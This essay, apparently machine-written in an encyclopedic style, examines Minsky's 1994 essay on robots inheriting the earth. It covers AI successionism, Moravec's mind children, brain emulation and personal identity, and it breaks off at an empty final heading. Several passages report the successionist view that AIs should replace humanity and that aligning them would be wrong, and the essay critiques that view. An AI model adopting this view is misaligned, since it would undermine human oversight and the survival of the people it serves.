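# Marvin Minsky's "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?" and early AI successionism

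## The essay, its author and the idea of machine successors

*Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* is an October 1994 *Scientific American* essay by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Minsky predicts that people will replace the failing parts of their bodies, and eventually their brains, with machinery. He concludes that robots will inherit the earth, "but they will be our children". Some readers now see the essay as an early example of AI successionism, the view that artificial minds should take humanity's place, even if humans die out. The term came into use about thirty years after the essay. How well it fits depends on which of several claims Minsky was making and who he thought the heirs would be.

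By 1994 Minsky had been working on thinking machines for more than forty years. According to the magazine's note on him, he and a colleague built the first neural network learning machine in 1951. He later co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he was still a professor. His book *The Society of Mind* presents a mind as a large collection of simple processes, none of them intelligent by itself, and he draws on it in the essay to explain why he sees no special ingredient that machines must lack. He was also the doctoral adviser of Eric Drexler, the engineer who did most to spread the idea of building things atom by atom. Minsky follows Drexler on technology and the roboticist Hans Moravec in describing machines as our children, and the essay's short reading list includes Drexler's *Nanosystems* and Moravec's *Mind Children*.

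Minsky argues that human bodies wear out because natural selection rewards early reproduction and does little for long lives, and that curing diseases one at a time does not stop the wear. Brains learn slowly and can hold only so much, and he suspects that the species has already reached a plateau. He proposes replacing the parts of both. Surgeons already replace some organs, and he expects that as researchers learn how each region of the brain works, they will extend it, attach accessories to it and finally replace it with something better, until nothing of the original remains. Minsky admits that the resulting person would be a machine. He asks whether machines will replace us, but sees little sense in talking of "us" and "them", and prefers Moravec's suggestion that we think of future intelligent machines as our own "mind-children". He thinks no popular system of ethics is ready for the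 questions of how many of these children to make, what they should know and who should decide.

All of this depends on nanotechnology, which for Minsky and Drexler meant building things by placing each atom or molecule exactly where the builder wants it. That is narrower and much more ambitious than the word's current meaning, which covers almost any engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre. The key device would be an assembler, a general-purpose machine that builds at atomic scale and can copy itself, so one assembler could soon become many. Nobody had built one in 1994, but Minsky expected the new fabrication machines "in the decades to come".

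### Two versions of the text

The essay circulates in two versions that differ in places. The magazine version is available online in a third-party transcription. The web version is Minsky's own copy of *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) on an MIT site. It carries the note "with some minor revisions" and a last-modified date of January 1997.

Most of the differences are small. The web version has extra section headings, such as "The Failures of Ethics", and repeats a passage about genes. The magazine version has picture captions, including one on Cog, a robot then under construction at MIT. A few differences in wording change the tone. In the magazine, products built atom by atom "could lead" to computers as small as synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, while the web version has "will lead".

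A more important difference is in Minsky's warning about things that can reproduce themselves, among which he counts human beings. In the magazine, we must "take care to maintain control over" such things. On the web, we must take care "when dealing with" them. Anyone who quotes the sentence to show whether Minsky expected people to stay in charge of their machine successors needs to say which version it comes from. The difference in wording is weak evidence that he changed his mind. The note on the web version suggests that he revised the text after publication, but the repeated passage looks like a leftover from a draft, and the magazine's editors may have added the words about control.

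The magazine version also has a standfirst, a short summary under the title, which the web version lacks. Scientific American's archive entry for *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) still includes it. The standfirst answers the title's question with "Yes, as we engineer replacement bodies and brains using nanotechnology", and adds that "we" will live longer and be wiser. The heirs in this answer are people like the reader, rebuilt, whereas in the essay's last paragraph they are our children. Editors usually write standfirsts, so the wording may not be Minsky's, but it fairly summarizes his opening paragraph, which he never quite reconciles with the closing one.

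### Where the word "successionism" comes from

Later critics of successionism credit the name to Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley. On 12 October 2024, in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch used the word, for want of a better term, to mean accepting machines as a species that will replace humanity, and accepting human extinction within our lifetimes as part of the process. Others may have used the word earlier in conversation or on social media. Critch listed regarding AI systems as humanity's children as one of the attitudes that can lead to successionism, though it doesn't have to.

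A year later, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit used the fuller phrase in the title of his essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. In May 2026, the journalist Sigal Samuel introduced it to general readers in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, where she still called it a "relatively new term".

The view was familiar before it was called successionism. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes influential technologists who believe that AIs are "humanity's rightful heir" and should be in control or even replace humans. It quotes AI scientists including Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expects that humans "will not remain the crown of creation", and Richard Sutton.

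Samuel's definition is the most useful one to compare with the essay because it is specific. She writes that AI successionists see artificial intelligence as humanity's rightful heir and the next step in cosmic evolution. They believe that AIs could become our moral superiors, and conclude that it would be wrong to hold the machines down or align them with human values. They think people should instead usher in AI and hand over the world to it, "Even if that means we go extinct." In September 2025 Samuel attended a symposium in New York on the idea of a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace us. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised the event, and the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. One researcher from a major AI company told her that it would be all right if no humans survived, since AIs learn from human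 text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

Alignment, which Samuel's definition mentions, is the problem of making an AI system's aims match what people intend or value. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) as arguing that the central challenge of advanced AI is getting the machine's objectives to agree with human values, rather than intelligence itself. Russell therefore sees a powerful machine with aims of its own as the danger, whereas the successionists Samuel describes think it wrong to impose human aims on a superior being. Minsky's essay does not use the term "alignment", although he had raised a version of the problem in 1984.

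### Forecast, approval and call to action

Successionism in Samuel's sense contains three claims that people often confuse: that machines will succeed us (a forecast), that it would be good if they did (a value judgement), and that we should bring it about (a call to action). Many people who worry about AI accept the forecast and reject the other two. Someone can also think that a world of wise machines would be good and still deny that anyone now alive has the right to bring it about.

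The forecast that machines will succeed humans is much older than the term "successionism". On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines", signed "Cellarius" and written by Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist. Butler applied Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then less than four years old, to machinery, which he treated as a kind of mechanical life in constant evolution. He concluded that humans were creating their own successors as the dominant species. Unlike a successionist, he called for war on the machines and the destruction of every one of them. It is hard to say how seriously he meant this. He worked the idea into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a society has long ago destroyed most of its mechanical inventions, and readers have since disagreed about how much of it is satire. A definition of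 successionism that covered everyone who made the forecast would have to include Butler, even though his letter opposed the outcome.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation for why the claims run together so easily. Kulveit expects ideologies to spread if they present the replacement of humanity as "desirable, heroic, or inevitable", because each description eases the discomfort of people who build AI and also know the arguments about its dangers. His adjectives correspond closely to the three claims. "Inevitable" belongs to the forecast and "desirable" to the value judgement, while "heroic" flatters those who act. One of his examples is a passage in which Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil use a forecast as a recommendation, writing that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. One commenter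 on Kulveit's essay objected that he explains his opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. The objection is fair, and Kulveit's account of why an idea spreads leaves open whether it is true.

People can also move from predicting machine successors to approving of them through an argument about evolution. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* objects that many of these thinkers confuse evolution with progress, assuming that we should welcome whatever evolution tends toward. But selection favors whatever reproduces, and it can produce arms races that waste resources, cause suffering and leave a species no better off than its ancestors. The objection is relevant to Minsky, who describes his machines as a continuation of human evolution by other means. It would count against him if he inferred that the outcome is good because evolution leads to it, but not if he thought it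 good for some other reason, such as longer lives and greater wisdom.

The value judgement also has to be about a particular kind of succession, since nobody could approve of every possible one. Kulveit complains that successionists often defend the modest claim that some future handover might be desirable, then assume the much stronger claim that whatever handover is likely to happen if nobody prevents it would be good. He is willing to consider the modest claim, provided a far wiser humanity makes the decision after reflection.

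### Two routes to a world of machines

Machines could take humanity's place in two ways. In gradual replacement, existing people become machines part by part, so the future population consists of those same people or their continuations. In the second, engineers build separate successors, new machines that were never human, and these take over. The results might look much the same to an outside observer, but the difference would matter greatly to the people alive at the start, who would get new bodies only under gradual replacement.

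The philosopher Émile Torres would apply the label "AI successionist" only to people who want separate, autonomous machines to displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island". In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) contrasts them with a larger group in Silicon Valley who want to merge with machines or upload their own minds. Samuel also draws this distinction, noting that some people at the New York symposium were transhumanists, who hope for radical life extension, cognitive enhancement and eventually mind uploading, and who want some version of humanity to continue. Much of Minsky's essay is consistent with their views.

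The essay describes both routes, however. Minsky writes about gradually replacing every part of the body and brain. He also asks how much knowledge a newly built brain should start with and how many mind-children we should produce, which are questions about minds that did not exist before. He refuses to speak of "us" and "them" just where he moves from one route to the other.

Torres also distrusts the label because it makes gradual replacement look harmless. People who hope to become posthuman often say, or imply, that ordinary humans could carry on beside them. Torres calls this the "coexistence view" and finds it implausible, because unmodified humans would be useless to their successors and would go on consuming resources that the successors could use for other things, so they would soon die out. Minsky expects most people to fear the change and others to want it, and he mentions a right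 to die if we wish, but he does not say what would happen to people who want to go on living as they are. Torres's conclusion is less certain than it sounds, since it assumes that posthumans would see their unmodified relatives only as a drain on resources. Parents and grandparents also consume resources, and most children do not want to be rid of them. Even if we call machines our children, whether they would feel the same depends on what they care about.

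## How Minsky gets from failing organs to a replaced brain

Minsky's case for replacing the brain starts with old age. He cites estimates by Roy Walford, a pathologist at UCLA, that the average human life lasted about 22 years in ancient Rome, about 50 in developed countries in 1900 and about 75 in the United States in the 1990s. Yet the longest lives in all three populations lasted around 115 years. Minsky concludes that medicine had let more people grow old but had not raised the maximum lifespan.

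His figure was slightly low even then, since Jeanne Calment of France was 119 when the essay appeared. She died in 1997 at 122, and no one with reliable records has lived longer, so the general pattern has held for three more decades.

### Why bodies wear out

Minsky explains that natural selection favours early breeders because descendants multiply with each generation. It does little to favour genes that keep adults alive after they have raised their young, and may even favour genes that kill parents who would compete with their offspring. One kind of octopus starves itself after spawning, but lives twice as long if someone removes a certain gland. Minsky suggests that humans live almost twice as long as other primates because our helpless infants need grandparents as well as parents to pass on what they know.

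Changing our genes might help, but Minsky doubts that it would be enough. By his count, a few thousand genes separate us from chimpanzees and gorillas, and perhaps 100 of them account for our extra years, but changing another 100 might not add another century. Bodies wear out because cells make random chemical mistakes, which are too varied for the body to correct them all. To repair large-scale damage, a body would need a catalogue of which types of cells belong where. Computers keep spare copies of their most important programs and check the working copies for errors, but no animal does anything similar. Minsky presumes that evolution could not produce such a scheme, because correcting every error would stop mutation and leave the animal's descendants unable to adapt.

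That last step is weak. Adaptation depends on mutations in eggs and sperm, so a body could check its heart or brain cells against a master plan and leave the reproductive cells alone. Minsky also thought humans were the longest-lived warm-blooded animals, but biologists have since estimated that bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years. He explains well why evolution did not give us longer lives, but he doesn't show that biological engineering never could.

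### From spare parts to a copied brain

Minsky treats replacing most organs as ordinary engineering, describing hearts as "merely clever pumps", muscles and bones as motors and beams, and digestive systems as chemical reactors. The brain is different because someone who received another person's brain would lose the knowledge and mental processes that made them who they were. Surgeons might still patch a worn brain with cells grown from fetal tissue. The new tissue would lack the lost knowledge, but Minsky thinks the brain probably stores each piece of knowledge in several places, so the rest of the brain could retrain the new part.

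Large grafts now look less far-fetched. Hashemi (2026), in *Scientists Created Mice With Half-Human Brains*, describes mice whose cortex, the brain's outer layer, grew from human-derived cells. But growing a cortex in a mouse is still far from restoring an old person's memories. Grafts of living tissue would also wear out, so Minsky turns to copying the brain in other materials.

To copy a brain, engineers would have to know how each synapse relates to the two cells it joins, and how it responds to hormones, nutrients and other chemicals nearby. They would not need every detail, Minsky argues, because a brain that depended on every detail would never have worked. Each biological system has evolved to be unaffected by most details of what happens in the smaller systems it depends on. A functional copy, which reproduces what each part does to the others, should therefore be enough.

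The argument shows that a brain can tolerate a lot of random variation in its parts, but not which of the remaining details matter to an engineer. Researchers still don't know, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The report defines an emulation as a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal chain of cause and effect at a chosen level of detail, which is close to Minsky's idea. Besides neurons and synapses, a faithful emulation might need to include glial cells (brain cells other than neurons) and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole circuits.

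Neuroscientists partly agree with Minsky. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them and found that 70.5% thought long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses. Most thought that reading memories from a brain would require information about structures about 500 nanometres across, but not atomic-level detail. They disagreed about the scales in between. The median estimate was a 40% chance that an emulation built from an ideally preserved brain could in theory reproduce its owner's long-term memory behaviour, rising to 62% if researchers had also recorded the brain's cells in life. Only about 8% of those invited took part, so the figures are a rough guide to opinion in the field.

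### How long it would take to build

Minsky imagines a million construction machines that each build 1,000 parts per second. Together they would build a billion parts per second and finish a machine with a trillion parts in about 17 minutes, which is consistent with his phrase "mere minutes". But he also estimates that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and at one part per synapse the same machines would need about 28 hours.

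A day is still very fast. The larger problem is that the calculation counts each synapse as one part, although the machines would have to place every atom in it. If each artificial synapse contained a billion atoms, a modest number for its size, and each machine placed 1,000 atoms per second, the million machines would need about three million years.

Self-copying is supposed to solve this problem. If one assembler takes a week to copy itself, and every copy does the same, the number doubles each week and passes a billion after 30 weeks. After 50 weeks there would be about a million billion assemblers, enough to do the atom-by-atom job in roughly a day. So the essay's timetable could hold even if its number of parts is wrong by a very large factor, provided that the assemblers work, rarely fail and never run short of energy or materials.

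Nobody has built such an assembler. Researchers at IBM spelled "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms in 1989, but they pushed the atoms into place one by one on a very cold surface. The chemist Richard Smalley later argued that a general-purpose assembler was impossible, because its mechanical fingers would be too thick to control every atom in a chemical reaction and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler replied that his designs did not use such fingers, and that the ribosomes in living cells already build proteins to precise specifications. Cells do show that molecular machinery can copy itself, but they make a limited range of products in water, and Minsky needed much more than that.

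### Knowing what to build

All of these calculations assume that the builders already have a complete description of the brain. Minsky mentions "the necessary knowledge" only in parentheses, but researchers are still far from having it for a human brain.

Researchers have complete maps at the level of single synapses only for small animals. In *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026), Januszewski and Jain announced a map of the whole brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly, the largest brain map to date. The largest mapped human sample is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that the team that mapped it had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Mapping costs have fallen fast, from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, partly because AI now does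 much of the tracing. Even at $100 each, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion.

A wiring map also leaves out much of what the cells do. No one has yet recorded the activity of more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, cell by cell, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording a whole mammal brain this way to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future.

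Working models are similarly limited. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company Eon connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body and hoped to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Eon had not yet released the part that linked brain and body. Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* describes a much larger model, with about 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. But the largest piece of mouse cortex reconstructed in detail so far holds about 120,000 neurons, so most of the model's wiring cannot come from a map of one particular mouse, and Minsky's proposal requires a copy of a particular person. Neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave a median estimate of around 2125 for the first human brain emulation, although AI may speed up the work.

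### How much a person remembers

A replacement brain would have to hold what its owner knows, and Minsky thought this was surprisingly little. He relied on Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, who reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and later took memory tests. Merkle (1988) explains the method in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*. Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and measured how much information came out. Many of the tests used multiple-choice or true/false questions, which detect even vague memories. To allow for correct guesses, researchers often compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material. Dividing the amount remembered by the time spent learning gave about two bits per second for every kind of material. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question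 when both answers are equally likely.

At two bits per second for 12 hours a day, a person would store 86,400 bits a day and about 3.15 billion bits in 100 years. That is around 400 megabytes, less than a compact disc holds. The arithmetic in Minsky's other example is also correct. He puts the complete works of Shakespeare at 130 million bits, which would take just over four years to memorise at the same rate.

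A newer estimate is higher but leads to a similar conclusion. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the rate at which people take in and act on information at about 10 bits per second. A skilled typist types about 10 characters per second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. This rate measures behaviour rather than long-term memory, but someone who absorbed 10 bits every second for 100 years would still take in less than four gigabytes. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses could hold about 50 terabytes, more than ten thousand times as much. Zheng and Meister also share Minsky's doubts about photographic memory. The record holder at memorising binary digits took in only about five bits per second.

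Both estimates leave out anything that does not affect the result of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of a typist who strikes a key slightly harder, which adds no information because the text stays the same. This makes sense for measuring typing, but we may want a copy of a person to keep their gestures and habits. Merkle notes that Landauer did not measure how much people learn when learning to ride a bicycle. Minsky saw no reason why skills should need much more, but he had no measurements either. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called Zheng and Meister's findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but added that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025).

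Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions. Asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make something up, whereas a true emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing. Landauer's three billion bits are like a very long diary, since they record what a person can reproduce in tests. His figure suggests that such memories are easy to store, but we can't use it to work out how much of the brain we would have to copy to get the person. Detailed images of a whole human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, about five trillion times Landauer's figure. Most of that data is probably unnecessary, but nobody yet knows which parts we could safely discard.

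### Would the copy be the same person?

Minsky rejects brain transplants because they would remove the knowledge and processes that make up a person's identity. At most, this shows that a replacement brain must keep them to preserve that identity. He then assumes without argument that keeping them is also enough.

A defender could answer that there is nothing else to keep. In some operations surgeons cool a patient so deeply that the brain's electrical activity temporarily stops, yet *Structural brain preservation* reports no major effect on long-term memory or personality. So the person does not depend on unbroken brain activity. Our bodies also constantly replace their molecules. If surgeons replaced a brain in very small steps, as in Moravec's imagined neuron-by-neuron transfer, and the patient noticed no change, it would be hard to say which step had ended the patient's life.

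The best reply is that a functional copy need not be the only one. Builders who can make one copy of you can make two, or can make one while you are still alive. Two copies could lead separate lives, and they cannot both be you. If you died the day after a copy was made, someone would still have your memories, but it would not be obvious that you had survived. The surgical cases don't settle this, because those patients wake up with the same physical brain.

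The philosopher Derek Parfit accepted in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that duplicates of a person are not identical to the original, but argued that what matters is the continuation of our memories, intentions and character, not identity. Parfit's view would help Minsky, but Minsky would have to give up the ordinary promise that you yourself will live for centuries.

Gradual replacement more plausibly preserves a person than building a new brain does, because it never produces a second person. Minsky predicts gradual replacement in one passage, but his calculation about a million machines describes building a whole brain from scratch. Today's methods of mapping synapses also require cutting a dead brain into very thin slices. The first human copies, if anyone makes them, may therefore be brains built from scratch, which are less plausibly the original person.

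### The people who did not want longer lives

Before writing the essay, Minsky tried out his ideas on several groups and took "informal polls". To his amazement, at least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. They asked whether living 500 years wouldn't be boring, and what if you outlived all your friends. He does not say how many people he polled, who they were or exactly what he asked, so we can learn little about public opinion from the result.

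Minsky suspected that the doubters secretly felt they did not deserve such long lives. This is a guess about their motives, and it does not address boredom or loneliness. He contrasted them with his scientist friends, who had enough unsolved problems to fill many centuries. When people feared centuries of illness, he replied, fairly, that he was assuming perfect health.

He took one objection more seriously, that the old must die so that the young can clear away their worn-out ideas. He replied that humans are approaching their intellectual limits, so new generations would still miss larger ideas beyond their grasp. As evidence, he asked whether Einstein was a better scientist than Archimedes, and whether any recent playwright had surpassed Euripides. But physicists today can solve problems that Archimedes could not have stated, even if none of them is cleverer than he was. If the limits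 are real, they are a reason to improve people's minds, but they do not by themselves show that the old should stay alive.

Minsky found it worrying that so many people were resigned to dying, and wondered whether they might be dangerous because they felt they had little to lose. He never considered their reluctance a reason not to proceed, though he was proposing to change the whole species and most of the people he asked disliked even the first part of the proposal, a longer life. If long life were only a private choice, he would not have needed to consider their reluctance, since people who did not want to live 500 years could refuse.

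### Capable machines came first

In his last calculation, Minsky observes that events in computer chips happen millions of times faster than events in brain cells, and concludes that we could design mind-children to think a million times faster than we do. To them, half a minute would feel like 30 million seconds, or about 347 days, and an hour like 114 years. The arithmetic is right, but faster components do not guarantee a faster mind. A computer that imitates a brain needs many steps to reproduce what one cell does, and it has to do this for billions of cells. Zanichelli and colleagues write that, on current hardware, simulating a mammal's brain even at its natural speed strains memory and the connections between processors.

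The AI systems that write software and prove theorems in 2026 run on etched chips, which are made by the kind of manufacturing whose randomness Minsky hoped to escape. Developers trained these systems largely on human writing, without copying anyone's brain. Minsky had allowed for something like this when he wrote that we could put the mind's methods into computers once we discovered how they work, but developers built today's systems without first making that discovery.

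The order of these changes matters because Minsky's refusal to speak of "us" and "them" makes most sense if people are turning into machines while the new minds appear. Instead, the new minds have appeared while people still have the same kind of bodies and brains they had in 1994.

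## Machines as children: Moravec's idea and the successionist reading

Minsky took the idea of mind children from Hans Moravec, but Moravec had expected intelligent robots to arrive before people changed their own bodies. In his account, people could join the robots later if they wanted to.

### Two kinds of inheritance

When *Mind Children* came out in 1988, Moravec was running the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. He thought humans inherit their bodies through genes and their knowledge through culture, which is passed on by example, language, books and, more recently, machines. Culture changes much faster than genes, but it still needs human brains. Once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, Moravec wrote, culture will pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He called this a genetic takeover.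 The term comes from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed that life began with self-copying clay crystals and that DNA later took over.

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) called intelligent machines "the children of our minds" because, in his view, they learn our skills, share our goals and take their shape from our values. He expected that libraries, at least, would preserve our biological heritage, though it would matter much less.

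To estimate when such machines might arrive, Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, started with the retina. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each updated about ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce each result, which makes a billion instructions per second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so he chose a compromise factor of 10,000 and arrived at ten trillion instructions per second. The choice of factor alone could make the answer ten times too high or too low. Ordinary graphics cards now perform more than ten trillion arithmetic operations per second.

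In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, written five months before Minsky's essay appeared, Moravec (1994) predicts that robots will advance through levels of animal intelligence, one per decade. General-purpose robots of the 2000s would have the brain power of a reptile and "the personality of a washing machine". Their successors in the 2010s would learn from success and failure, as mammals do. In the 2020s robots would match primates and rehearse each task in simulation before trying it. By the 2030s they would reason as well as people and begin to design their own successors. Machine reasoning has arrived ahead of this schedule, but general-purpose household robots are still rare.

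### What would become of the humans

Moravec thought many people would be disappointed to spend a long life listening to superintelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. For them he imagined an operation in which a robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that behaves the same way. The patient can press a button to switch between the tissue and the program, and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon removes that layer and repeats the process until the skull is empty and the whole mind runs on a computer. The old body dies, and the patient wakes up in a new one.

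In *After Life*, Moravec expected that even these patients would soon copy themselves, merge their memories with other people's and replace their own skills with better ones, until most of what they remembered had happened to someone else. He wrote that life, death and identity would "lose their present meaning".

He gave different accounts of what would happen to everyone else. In *Mind Children*, Moravec described a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Three years later he described machines spreading through the universe and leaving the Earth as a nature preserve, which "meek humans would inherit". In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) wrote that robot companies would do all the work, and their taxes would pay everyone a pension from birth. Only humans could vote, and they would write laws directly into the companies' software. Anyone who wanted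 to become a machine would have to give up the vote, the pension and legal standing as a human, and leave the Earth with a severance payment. Space would be more dangerous, and older machines there would probably absorb people who had waited too long before converting, for their materials and useful thoughts.

In the early 1990s, then, Moravec would have answered no to the question in Minsky's title, because under his plan the robots would get nearly everything except the Earth. The plan required voters to control machines far cleverer than themselves, and he had few qualms about keeping those machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build them to enjoy it. This is hard to reconcile with his idea of the machines as children. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, reports that Peter Asaro criticised one of Moravec's later books on the same grounds, because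 Moravec wanted to keep robots enslaved although he expected them to be as conscious and sensitive as people.

### What Minsky took from Moravec

Minsky adopted Moravec's term "mind-children" and his attitude toward them, but not the nature preserve or the pensions. He also changed the order of events, so that people first replace their own parts and the mind-children come later.

Minsky shifts between describing the future machines as people with new parts and describing them as our offspring. He first writes that by replacing every part of the body and brain "we'll be making ourselves into machines". In the next paragraph, he answers the worry about replacement by recommending Moravec's attitude to "those future intelligent machines", which is to think of them as our offspring. He then returns to replacing "your brain", but his discussion of speed begins with replacement brains and ends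 with mind-children designed to think faster than we do. When he discusses ethics, he imagines people "composed" to order instead of conceived by chance. In the last paragraph, he describes the robots only as our children.

Minsky's refusal to think in terms of "us" and "them" works well for people with replacement parts. Someone with an artificial hip is still one of us, and it would be hard to say which further replacement would make them one of "them". But creating new minds involves two parties from the start, the makers and the minds they make. Minsky asks who should decide the attributes of our mind-children, a question that makes sense only if someone other than the children might decide.

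Moravec usually kept the routes apart. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, quoted in an Elon University collection of predictions, he said that we can change ourselves and "also build new children". Others still confuse the two. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner at which the host told a group of AI workers that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, since people could upload their consciousness instead. But uploading would at best preserve a person, without giving them a child.

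### Is a machine a child?

You might call someone your child for at least three reasons: their body came from yours, they inherited what you know, or you made them.

Bodily continuity does not support Minsky's claim that robots will be our children. If a person's parts are replaced gradually, each new part joins a working body, so the resulting machine is a later stage of the same person rather than a child. Separately built successors have no such link to us, and storing human DNA in a library would not create one, just as keeping a stranger's birth certificate does not make you a relative.

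Moravec called the machines our children mainly because they would inherit our knowledge. A person whose brain surgeons replace piece by piece keeps what they know, but they remain the same person rather than becoming a child. The argument is stronger for separate successors now than it was in 1988, because developers train AI systems on an enormous amount of human writing. But students inherit knowledge from their teachers without becoming their children, and a machine could learn everything we know without caring about us. Moravec also claims that the machines would share our goals, which would make them much more like children, but he doesn't show how this would come about. Minsky leaves open what the new minds should inherit.

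Authorship fits separate successors best, since they would certainly be our work. But people also make bridges and bombs, so making something doesn't entitle it to inherit the earth. Authorship does make us responsible for what we create. Parents owe their children care, and most think they should eventually let them choose their own lives, which is roughly what the economist Robin Hanson asks for in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). But parents don't owe their children the whole world while they are still using it themselves.

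One of Minsky's examples fits the word "children" better than either route does. He imagines a scheme that would review two people's minds and compile "a new, merged mind" from them. This mind would inherit from both parents without being either of them. If such machines inherited the earth, it would be almost literally true to call them "our children", but Minsky mentions the idea only in passing, as an example of options nobody has seen before.

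In the same *Wired* interview, as Elon University quotes it, Moravec said that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before them. But children don't replace their parents in the way people fear robots will, because they continue the same species and their parents would have died anyway. The comparison is more awkward for Minsky because he also offers people the option of immortality. Children inherit when their parents die, but if people live for as long as they like, the robots will have to either share the earth with them or take it from them.

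### Could the heirs have minds?

Calling machines our mind-children assumes that they can have minds. Many thinkers deny this because they believe a machine will always lack some vital ingredient, such as consciousness or a soul. Minsky replies that in every proof they offer, they assume what they are trying to prove, the existence of a "magical spark that has no detectable properties". He thinks human thought has many ingredients rather than a single vital one, and that every machine built by 1994 lacked dozens or hundreds of them.

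He supports this with evidence from brain injuries. One injury can take away the ability to remember the names of animals, another can take away the ability to make long-range plans, and a third can make someone prone to suddenly uttering dirty words. It would be strange for damage to remove such specific abilities if thinking were a single indivisible power.

Minsky then explains why computers of the time broke down so easily. AI researchers had several ways to represent knowledge, including if-then rules, sentences of logic and "frames", structures like forms to fill in, which Minsky had introduced in the 1970s. A program usually relied on one of these, and if it failed, the program stopped or gave worthless results. People represent the same thing in several ways, so when one approach fails they try another. Minsky thinks this is what understanding consists of. He argues that the brain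 does it with "societies of agencies", groups of processes that run several scenarios at once while higher-level processes track their performance and correct mistakes. Once we learn how these societies work, he writes, we can put them into computers. If you saw a machine recover from difficulties in this way, he adds, "you'd certainly think it was conscious".

This is a good account of flexible thinking, but its last step is weak, because what we would think about a machine does not settle whether it feels anything. AI agents in 2026 routinely switch methods when one fails, and people still disagree about whether they are conscious.

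Minsky is also too quick to say that all his opponents assume a spark. The philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" (1980) imagines a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook. He seems to people outside to understand the language, but he doesn't. The example relies on our judgement about the man and mentions no special ingredient. Minsky's theory suggests the reply that the man is only one agency in a larger system, and that no single agency in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. This reply works fairly well for understanding but less well for experience, because I can detect my own pain even if an outside observer can't.

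The philosopher David Chalmers later used cases like Moravec's operation to argue that a close enough functional copy of a conscious brain is conscious too. If the patient's experience faded as the surgeon replaced each part, the patient would still sincerely report that nothing had changed, and Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience. The argument gives much less support to the claim that newly designed minds would be conscious, since they would not be copies of anyone's brain.

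In *Mind Children*, Moravec gave the question even less attention. In his *New Yorker* review, *No Loyalty to DNA*, Leithauser (1989) complained that Moravec first put "pleasure" and "pain" in quotation marks when describing a robot's signals of success and danger, then dropped the marks and treated the words as if they meant the same for robots as for people.

If Minsky's robot heirs were not conscious, it would be no comfort that we had made them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a society of technological wonders that contains no conscious beings, which he calls "a Disneyland without children". Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, describes a similar world, in which systems like the game-playing program AlphaZero keep surpassing earlier achievements in science and culture but nobody is conscious of any of it. He doubts that such a world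 would have much value. He also asks how many of us would accept a longer life if we had to spend the extra years like sleepwalkers, unaware of what we were doing, even if we gained encyclopaedic knowledge or became brilliant pianists. Minsky's promise of longer lives and greater wisdom would be worth little without consciousness.

### How later writers cite the essay

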